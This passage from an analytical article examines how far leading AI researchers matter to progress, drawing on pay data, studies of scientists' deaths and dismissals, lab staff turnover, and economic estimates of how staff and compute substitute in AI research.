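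In the same article, 宁 compares high pay to insurance. A failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan in electricity and worn hardware, so paying a few million to someone who can prevent one is cheap. The extra pay goes to whichever job is the current bottleneck, and the same person earns less if the bottleneck moves, employers run out of cash, or spending on data centres falls.

### What a hundredfold pay gap shows

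Epoch AI estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary post after a doctorate, to over $30 million for a superstar. This gap of about 600-fold combines differences between employers with differences between colleagues. An ordinary researcher at a frontier laboratory on $1 million earns 20 times as much as the postdoc, but much of that difference comes from the employer, since a postdoc does not become 20 times better by joining OpenAI. Only the remaining 30-fold gap, between colleagues in the same kind of laboratory, might be good evidence of differences in ability.

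Pay has also risen faster than people's ability could have. Average pay at OpenAI's British company more than doubled in a year, from £1.1 million to £2.3 million. 华尔街见闻 reported that doctoral interns at Chinese technology companies can earn 5,000 or 6,000 yuan a day, up about tenfold from around 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier.

Wealth from shares is an even worse guide, because it depends heavily on when people joined. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates that Anthropic's outstanding share awards were worth nearly $44 million per employee at the offer price of $83. Reuters' *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that options outstanding at the end of 2023 let staff buy shares for 52 cents on average, and that administrative staff received equity too. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 598 employees other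 than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Reuters could not verify the estimate. For comparison, Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Hill's chief executive said that early junior hires should be better off than senior people who joined just before the offering.

The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, is not a researcher, but his pay shows how much the choice of measure matters. He made $720,250 in 2025, according to Financial Express, because he received no new shares that year. But when he joined in 2024, he received 14 million options at $1.30 each. At the offer price, those would be worth about $1.1 billion on paper once he had earned them all. Comparing only his 2025 pay with Amodei's $17.96 million would give a badly misleading idea of what either man had gained from working there.

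We can still learn something from pay. A laboratory would be foolish to pay a superstar $30 million if two or three ordinary researchers could do the same work and the superstar knew no secrets, managed nobody and posed no threat at a rival. So employers who offer such sums presumably believe they are buying something they cannot get by hiring more people. They could be wrong. Epoch AI raises the possibility that laboratories misjudge how much quality matters, and TASTE suggests that even experienced researchers find it hard to recognise quality before seeing the results.

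The superstar effect is also compatible with large real differences between researchers. Epoch AI points out that research draws on several skills, such as inventing algorithms, writing research code and coordinating large numbers of chips. If these multiply together, modest advantages in each can produce a large advantage overall. Somebody 30 per cent better than the median at each of five skills would produce 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times as much. This matches the AI Futures Project's ratio for taste alone only by coincidence. Someone with better taste and better engineering could be further ahead.

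A researcher paid 30 times as much as another could therefore be 10 per cent better, four times better or 30 times better, and we can't tell which from pay alone. The size of the difference in ability matters for forecasts in which AI systems imitate leading researchers. If the best were 100 times better than average, copying them would speed up research far more than copying ordinary researchers. The only direct estimate of the gap in taste is a factor of 3.7. It rests on the opinions of 12 people, but they were at least asked about research, whereas pay is set by employers bidding against each other.

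## Whether leading researchers can be replaced

Losing a $30 million researcher may badly hurt a laboratory while hardly affecting the field, because someone elsewhere might soon have the same ideas. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent and the credit, but the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time without him. A researcher's counterfactual impact depends on how much later someone else would have made the same advance.

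### Simultaneous discovery

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases. In 179 of them two people or groups made the discovery, in 51 three did, and in two nine did. Merton thought that even when a discovery was credited to one person, others had often been working on it too and had stopped when the answer was published.

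Merton still saw room for genius. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made independently, and that it took 30 other scientists to match those 32. Science could have had any one of these discoveries without Kelvin, but replacing him would have taken many scientists.

Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model of Merton's cases. A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples attract nobody, 368 attract one person, 184 attract two, 61 attract three and 15 attract four. Merton's counts for two, three and four discoverers were 179, 51 and 17, which is quite close. If *m* people reach for each apple on average, then

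chance that nobody else reaches for your apple = *e*^(−*m*)

With *m* = 1 this is 37 per cent, so more than a third of the pickers have picked an apple that no one else would have picked. With *m* = 3 it falls to 5 per cent. The more crowded a field is, the less any one discovery depends on the person who made it. But neither figure is a measurement, because Merton's cases are not a random sample of discoveries and real researchers crowd around fashionable problems.

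AI has some well-documented cases. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses something such as an image into a few partly random numbers and learns to rebuild it from them. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted essentially the same method less than a month later. Both groups had to get around the fact that backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw. Both wrote the random number as

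*z* = *μ* + *σ* × *ε*

where the network chooses the average *μ* and the spread *σ*, and the noise *ε* comes from outside. Training can then adjust *μ* and *σ* as usual. In 2024 a leading machine-learning conference gave Kingma and Welling's paper its first Test of Time award. The award is well deserved, but without their paper the field would have waited about four weeks.

Reasoning models are a less clear case. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released reports on models that they had trained to reason by rewarding correct answers. Both had found that this worked without more elaborate techniques, such as searching through a tree of possible next steps. OpenAI had announced o1 four months earlier without explaining how to build it, so the two companies had no published method to copy, but they knew that such a model was possible and worth a lot of compute.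 Their reports show how quickly others can follow a leader, but not how soon they would have built such models without one.

Some ideas would not soon have been found by someone else. The Kaplan rule for dividing compute between model size and training text stood for two years before DeepMind corrected it, even though every laboratory that followed it was wasting compute. Price compares discoveries to apples, and few groups could afford to reach for this one.

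### What happens when a star dies

Economists have studied what happens when a leading scientist dies suddenly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They belonged to an elite of about 10,000, roughly the top 5 per cent of the profession. The deaths had to be sudden because colleagues can prepare for the end of a long illness. Ordinary break-ups between collaborators would also be misleading, since people often part when the work is going badly.

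The researchers found 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author at an American medical school. They matched these co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed. Co-authors who lost a star published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and their output did not recover. Each star had 47 such co-authors on average, so their combined loss was about the normal output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

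Azoulay and colleagues also tried to explain the fall, and their results suggest that co-authors had lost a source of ideas. The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, and for co-authors of the most cited stars. If the star had supplied a missing skill in joint projects, the fall should have been much steeper for close and recent collaborators than for others, but the difference was small and could have been chance. If the star had mainly helped through connections, co-authors of stars with good connections at the main American funding agency should have lost more, and they did not.

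When a leading scientist dies, the field may fare better than the scientist's collaborators. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed the small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died, and compared them with similar fields whose eminent scientists had not died. It defined each field by the topics of the scientist's recent papers rather than by citations or collaborations. After the deaths, collaborators published less in these fields, but other scientists published more. The increase averaged 8 per cent in the working-paper version, as quoted in *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015).

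Most of these newcomers came from other fields and were not the star's established competitors. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still active. They found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders out, though fewer outsiders entered where the star's surviving collaborators held such influence.

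Other people made up for the loss of the star, but they did different work than the star would have done. A leading researcher may have a modest effect on how much a field discovers and a large effect on its direction.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed the facilities of some science departments but not others. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how well a department's research was going.

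Waldinger found that losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a department's output and the average. The loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissals of star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' role in attracting other successful scientists.

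These are losses to departments, however, and not necessarily to science as a whole. Max Born went from Göttingen to Britain and Richard Courant to New York, and both kept working. In a separate study of the same dismissals, Waldinger found no evidence that scientists who stayed became less productive after losing colleagues in their own department. The departments presumably declined because they had lost good people and could not hire others like them. This fits the finding that a star's death hurt researchers who worked on the same topic, whether or not they worked in the same building.

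### What carries over to AI

These effects are probably a different size in AI. A life scientist with an ordinary grant can enter a field after its leading researcher dies. Testing a rival to a leading AI researcher's method at full scale takes thousands of chips, so a newcomer usually has to persuade a frontier laboratory to support the work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as high-energy physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the research. Frontier AI looks more like high-energy physics than biomedicine in this respect.

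Equipment mattered less to most German science in the 1930s than chips matter to AI now. A mathematician could work without a building, but an AI laboratory that lost a tenth of its chips would have to cancel experiments the same day. The laboratory could recover by buying more chips, just as the bombed German departments could recover by replacing what they had lost.

It seems likely that AI researchers gain ideas from a star who works on the same problems, and that a dominant researcher discourages some alternatives. But the biggest difference is that a star who leaves an AI laboratory is usually working at another within weeks.

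### Departures from AI laboratories

In late 2020 and early 2021 a group led by Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left OpenAI to found Anthropic. It included five of the ten researchers who published the Kaplan scaling rule. One of them, Tom Brown, was also first author on the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic released its first public model, Claude, on the same day as GPT-4, and later became one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Anthropic's rise from nothing to the frontier within a few years is some evidence that leading researchers are irreplaceable, but OpenAI stayed in front after losing the researchers who left to start Anthropic. Both companies also raised billions of dollars, which may explain part of their progress. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have done if those researchers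 had stayed, so their departure might have delayed GPT-4 by a year or not at all.

Meta's hiring in 2025 is a little easier to study because OpenAI had published credits for o1. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported in June that Meta had hired Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shuchao Bi from OpenAI. Zhao and Ren were among o1's 21 foundational contributors. Three more of the 21, Trapit Bansal, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, left OpenAI for Meta the same summer, bringing the total to nearly a quarter of the group.

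OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but it must have done most of the work before the researchers left for Meta. Meta launched its Muse models in 2026. Some of its other prized recruits did not stay long. Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta's $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Pang, whom Meta had reportedly hired from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million, left for OpenAI after seven months. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reports that Tulloch delayed leaving until Muse was out, which suggests that somebody thought the timing mattered, though the delay might have been only a courtesy.

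It is hard to tell how much of Muse is due to the people from OpenAI, because Meta was also reorganising its AI work, hiring from other rivals and spending heavily on data centres. DeepSeek and Moonshot had already described how to train a reasoning model, so Meta could have learned much of what it needed by reading. Researchers also choose when to leave. If they tend to go just after a project succeeds, their old laboratory will seem to slow down without them even if they made no difference. If they leave a failing laboratory, it may seem to recover. Unlike the studies of sudden deaths, no study of AI departures avoids this problem.

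Some researchers have moved so often that it would be hard to say which laboratory's results to count. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI, and then went to Meta. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, but that he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days after Shazeer announced his departure, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

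### Counting who comes and goes

Broader counts include less famous researchers. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. At least three-fifths therefore joined DeepMind's competitors.

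The table sets Zeki's ratios beside older figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which Fortune (2025) reported.

| Laboratory | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Recent hires still there (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 78% |

The first column depends heavily on growth. A laboratory that loses a tenth of its staff in a year makes 11 hires for every departure if it doubles in size, but only one if its size stays the same. Anthropic's 22 therefore partly reflects how fast it is expanding. The second column shows that OpenAI had already lost a third of the people it hired over two years, during which it remained one of the leading laboratories. It could evidently replace most of them, but the figure covers all employees, so it doesn't show whether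 OpenAI could replace its best researchers.

Specialists in language models and related systems grew in number at DeepMind but became a smaller share of its staff. Nolan describes a net loss of this expertise, since these specialists made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and only 15.6 per cent of new recruits. However, DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so about 31 specialists arrived for every 19 who departed. These figures don't show whether the new specialists are as good as those who left. DeepMind has also lost 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors.

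Counts of Meta's hires and departures conflict. 宁 reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 over twelve months, according to an August 2026 tally of LinkedIn profiles by People in AI. Zeki's figure of three hires per departure is for 2025 and includes engineers, which may explain some of the difference. 宁 cautions that the LinkedIn data is self-reported and good only for rough comparisons. In the same tally, Meta loses about 19 per cent of its research scientists a year, which implies that it has more than 4,000. Most of this turnover must therefore involve people well below the rank of leading researchers.

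### How training recipes spread

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 ways of ordering its training data, at $5 million each, and one works. A researcher who joins a rival can tell the rival which one worked, saving it up to $95 million on the other 19. The first laboratory can still use the method but has lost its lead. The field has gained, because the rival doesn't have to repeat the failed trials.

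华尔街见闻 compares AI labs to restaurants. A few chefs know how to cook a dish, and their restaurants do well until one of them changes jobs. After that, no restaurant stays ahead for long, but there are more good places to eat. Anthropic seems to have benefited from many such job changes. According to People in AI's tally, its researchers had been there for a median of only 0.8 years but had more than a decade of experience on average, so most of them must have learned much of what they know elsewhere.

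The law affects how quickly methods spread between AI companies. California does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had paid some staff in Britain to stay out of the industry for up to a year after they left. Such agreements protect the employer, but the field temporarily loses the researcher's work. Trade-secret law can stop people from taking files, but they will still remember which experiments failed.

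Rich companies can also prepare for departures by keeping spare teams, which other companies can't afford. 华尔街见闻 quotes a ByteDance employee who says that the company's AI research division, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that if a competitor hires away one whole team, the other can take over. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

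Someone at another large Chinese company described a plan that closely resembles the thought experiment from the forum, in which an expert picks the researchers whose departure would do the most harm. The company identified a rival's ten most important people, offered jobs to those who would move, and helped the others find investors for their own companies. If the plan worked, it would show that ten people matter a great deal to one laboratory, but not that AI research slowed down, since all ten would still be doing it.

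### When a refusal to work would slow research

Researchers who refuse to work on frontier AI at all are a different case, because no rival gains what their employer loses. Price's apples give a rough idea of the effect. If the refusers would have made a fraction *f* of all the finds, then

share of discoveries still made = (1 − *e*^(−(1−*f*)*m*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*m*))

In a crowded field with *m* = 3, if a group responsible for a tenth of the finds left, the others would still make 98 per cent of the discoveries. If the group were responsible for four-fifths of the finds, like the five prolific researchers in the invented laboratory near the start, the others would make only 47 per cent. The effect depends on the group's share of the finds, so a small group could have a large effect if contributions were concentrated enough. The model leaves out people who would take the vacant jobs, and most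 of the missing discoveries would be made later.

A refusal to work would therefore slow research most if it included most of the people who understood some essential step, at every leading laboratory, before they had taught it to anyone else. One laboratory's pretraining team could delay that laboratory by walking out in the middle of a large run, but its rivals would carry on. A refusal to work on a method that several companies already use would achieve little, because hundreds of people would know enough to continue. High turnover makes such shared methods more common, since researchers who change jobs take what they know to their new laboratory.

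Staff can have a lot of power over their employer without being able to slow the field. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within days, the board agreed to bring him back. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and had somewhere to go. But if they had carried it out, they would have continued much the same research at Microsoft.

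Refusals on grounds of conscience also differ from sudden deaths because, if the researchers most worried about the dangers of AI leave, their replacements will probably be less worried on average. Life scientists who entered a field after its star died took it in new directions. Replacements at an AI laboratory might do the same, perhaps by giving less time to the safety work that those who left cared about.

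## How extra funding changes the pace of research

Extra funding brings more people into AI research. One argument is that these newcomers will add little if the people with most of the ideas were already working on AI before the money came. Doubling the staff might then produce far more code but only slightly more progress.

### What newcomers add

The Pareto formula shows how much this could matter, though only as an illustration, since nobody has measured α for ideas in AI. Imagine everyone who could do AI research standing in a line, the most productive first, and suppose the field always hires from the front. The people it has hired are the top fraction *p* of the line, and they produce *p*^(1 − 1/α) of what the whole line could. Doubling the staff doubles *p*, so

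output after doubling / output before = 2^(1 − 1/α)

Doubling the staff raises output by 41 per cent if α = 2, but by only 10 per cent if α = 1.16 (the 80/20 case), so in that case ten newcomers produce about as much as one average incumbent. Doubling the output would take four times the staff if α = 2 and about 150 times if α = 1.16.

The AI Futures Project's estimates of research taste imply a much thinner tail. If they held for everyone in the line, and the field grew from the top 1 per cent of the line to the top 2 per cent, total taste would rise by about 80 per cent. If newcomers are as good on average as incumbents, doubling the number of researchers doubles output, however unequal researchers are.

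For AI's growth so far, it is probably closer to the truth to assume that newcomers are as good as existing researchers than that laboratories hired the ablest people first. The second assumption would require the ablest people to have chosen AI before it paid well, and nobody abler to have come of age since. Many able people were in physics or finance at the time, or still at school. Aidan Gomez was an intern at Google when he worked on the Transformer, and an entirely different group of people produced Chinchilla. Cole and Meyer found that physics departments gained good physicists roughly in proportion to how many they hired. But physics never grew as fast as AI laboratories have, so AI's newcomers may still be somewhat weaker on average.

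Doubling the number of researchers may not double the output, even if the newcomers are as good as the rest, because they may look for the same things. In Price's model of people reaching blindly for apples, going from one picker per apple to two, with everyone equally skilled, raises the number of apples picked by only 37 per cent, because several people often reach for the same apple. If a laboratory doubles its staff and its progress rises by 40 per cent, the recruits could be weaker, or they could be good but have the same ideas as everyone else.

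### Ideas that get harder to find

Output per researcher has also fallen in fields that have nothing to do with AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips has therefore fallen by about 7 per cent a year. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms.

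Less productive new hires cannot fully explain why the chip industry's pace of progress hardly changed while its number of researchers grew eighteenfold. If the industry had hired the best researchers first and ideas had stayed equally easy to find, progress would have become 4.2 times as fast with α = 2, and 1.5 times as fast even with α = 1.16. Each improvement must therefore also have become harder to find.

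Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 is the same percentage growth as going from 2 billion to 4 billion, although the second step adds a million times as many transistors. Chip researchers have become vastly more productive if productivity is measured by the number of transistors added. Percentages seem the sensible choice for AI, because a laboratory cares about the factor by which a new method cuts its compute bill.

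On that measure, productivity in AI research appears to be falling much faster than in chips. Tadepalli estimates that staff at frontier laboratories has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, progress per employee more than halved each year. Both numbers are uncertain, since the headcounts include salespeople and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. A fall in progress per employee could come from weaker recruits, harder ideas, duplicated work or too little compute, and headcounts can't show which.

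### Money also buys compute

The main reply to the argument about newcomers is that money also buys compute, which can make the best researchers more productive even if there are no more of them to hire. How much this helps depends on how staff and compute combine to produce research.

Economists describe such combinations with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one for AI research is

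effort = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *K* is compute for research, *L* is staff, and γ sets their relative weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and staff can replace each other. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions. When σ is between 0 and 1, whichever input is scarce eventually caps the output. When σ is above 1, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

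The table shows what the formula gives when a laboratory adds equally good staff but no compute, starting from equal weights.

| σ | Effort with twice the staff | With 10 times the staff | With 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a company doubles its staff, the exact value of σ makes little difference unless it is close to zero. It makes a very large difference for a hundredfold increase in research labor, which no company could achieve by hiring but which AI systems that do research might provide. Most of the work on σ therefore comes from people studying whether AI could speed up its own development.

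### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for frontier laboratories. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute halves and a laboratory responds by using exactly twice as much per employee, σ is 1. If it uses more than twice as much, σ is higher. In symbols,

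ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimate was 2.58, so laboratories used about six times as much compute per employee when its relative price halved. Taken at face value, this means people are a good substitute for compute. Extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

But frontier models also grew during this period, so a useful experiment may need more compute than it once did. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version that replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. Experiments of that size became more expensive relative to wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them rather than shifting spending to staff. The estimate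 of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the laboratory can also run more frontier-scale experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, yet the second version uses these data to estimate how laboratories adjust their experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its result could be badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

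The figure of 2.58 is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which is just low enough to make the two inputs complements rather than substitutes. Besides falling prices, laboratories had other reasons to buy more chips, since larger models worked well and investors offered money to build them. Some of what looks like substitution may therefore be an effect of funding. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for such influences using local wage levels, and got similar results.

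Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Growth rates collected in the paper give some support to the frontier-experiments version. The world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If both rates hold, the world can run fewer frontier-sized experiments each year.

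That would matter less if researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size were as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the same compute. But the Transformer and Chinchilla both gave much bigger gains at large scale, so small tests will probably miss some of the most valuable ideas.

Whitfill and Wu also treat all employees as alike, so neither estimate shows what happens when a laboratory hires weaker people. Tadepalli points out that models that simply add up research labour have the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI systems can do, so extra copies of those systems cannot make up for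 the tasks they can't do. By the same reasoning, if a laboratory lacks someone who can spot a promising direction, it won't help to hire more people without that ability.

### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. This would give the company 900 times as much labour of the same quality. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, though they stressed how uncertain they were.

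In the formula above, with equal weights and progress proportional to effort, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times corresponds to σ between about 0.5 and 0.93. The researchers' guesses therefore imply that compute would eventually cap progress, and most of them also said this. One reported that experiments were already being delayed by a wait for chips.

They expected labour to help more with small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. One also said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute. They disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that many people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing better could help a lot.

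The interviewees were five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, a small and biased sample. Forethought thinks they probably expect faster progress than most researchers do. The scenario is also more favorable than real hiring. It duplicates every researcher, including the best, which is impossible at any salary, and it provides free computing power to run the copies.

### How laboratories divide their money

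A laboratory's budget also gives a clue to how much each input adds to its research. If its managers spend sensibly, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much as the last dollar spent on compute, because otherwise they would move money from one to the other. The percentage rise in research effort from 1 per cent more of an input then equals that input's share of spending. If a third of the money goes on staff and the rest on compute, 10 per cent more staff raises effort by about 3 per cent, and 10 per cent more compute by about 7 per cent.

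Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that researchers' salaries made up roughly a third of training costs. They don't know the current share, and the estimate covers the cost of developing particular models rather than a laboratory's whole research budget.

Estimates based on ordinary research organisations are nearly the opposite. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) gave labour a weight of 0.8 and compute 0.2, because pay accounts for about 80 per cent of the value produced by American research and development organisations in general. With these weights, 10 per cent more staff would raise output by 8 per cent, while 10 per cent more compute would raise it by only 2 per cent. This helps explain why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. But the paper's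 index of machine-learning test results doubled in about three years or less. The weights also fit frontier laboratories badly, since these spend a much larger share of their money on chips than a typical research organisation does.

Experiments seem to take most of the compute budget. According to another Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. However, according to the press report that Whitfill and Wu relied on, OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research that year. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the report counted many unreleased or exploratory runs as training.

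Based on the average pay in its prospectus, Anthropic's staff cost about $1.7 billion from July to September 2026. That figure includes people who do no research. Calculating the share of research spending that goes to staff would require knowing the researchers' pay alone and the cost of the chips they used.

The division between staff and compute is also becoming less clear. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory can now use its chips to run experiments or to do some of the work it would once have hired people to do. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on such agents.

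They suggest several ways to fill these gaps. The best would be for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of the extra staff would be cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a lot from both together, σ would probably be low, meaning that researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other.

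### When progress pays for more progress

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help researchers find still better algorithms, even without more funding. More capable models can also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the first of these loops could keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in compute or human staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They found that the acceleration would continue only if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year.

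Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated how much each point has raised researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had not been clearly shown to help engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as its staff survey suggested, each point has added about 9 per cent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9 per cent is an average, and recent points may have added more than early ones. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

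The 15 per cent threshold applies when compute is fixed. Growing revenue and investment pay for more chips, so progress can keep accelerating even if each point adds less than 15 per cent. Frontier laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still provide most of the money the laboratories spend, so the laboratories' budgets depend heavily on what investors expect AI to earn. A successful product can change those expectations long before it makes a profit.

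### Whether ChatGPT sped up AI

A dispute over ChatGPT shows how hard it is to judge such a product's effect on the pace of research. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on one of the methods behind ChatGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give answers they are likely to prefer. Christiano hoped this work would lead to better methods for making AI safe. Critics argued that it had made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after ChatGPT's release, defends the work.

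Christiano replied that other people would have developed the method anyway, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding the method back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer, then made up most of the delay by increasing their spending more abruptly once they noticed what it could do.

In a later footnote, he guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these wild guesses, and he was defending his own record when he made them. But if they are even roughly right, one of the field's most influential researchers can make very little difference to its pace.

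Oliver Habryka, who helps run the LessWrong forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which together amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He credited most of this to RLHF. Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on making AI more capable that had set up RLHF training by then, and he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

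Christiano thought that ChatGPT, by letting the public talk to a language model easily, had mainly revealed how good the models already were. He thought people would have found this out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. This is a strong point, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, and made GPT-4 public less than four months later. But it depends on whether GPT-4 would have caused a similar stir without ChatGPT to make it easy to try.

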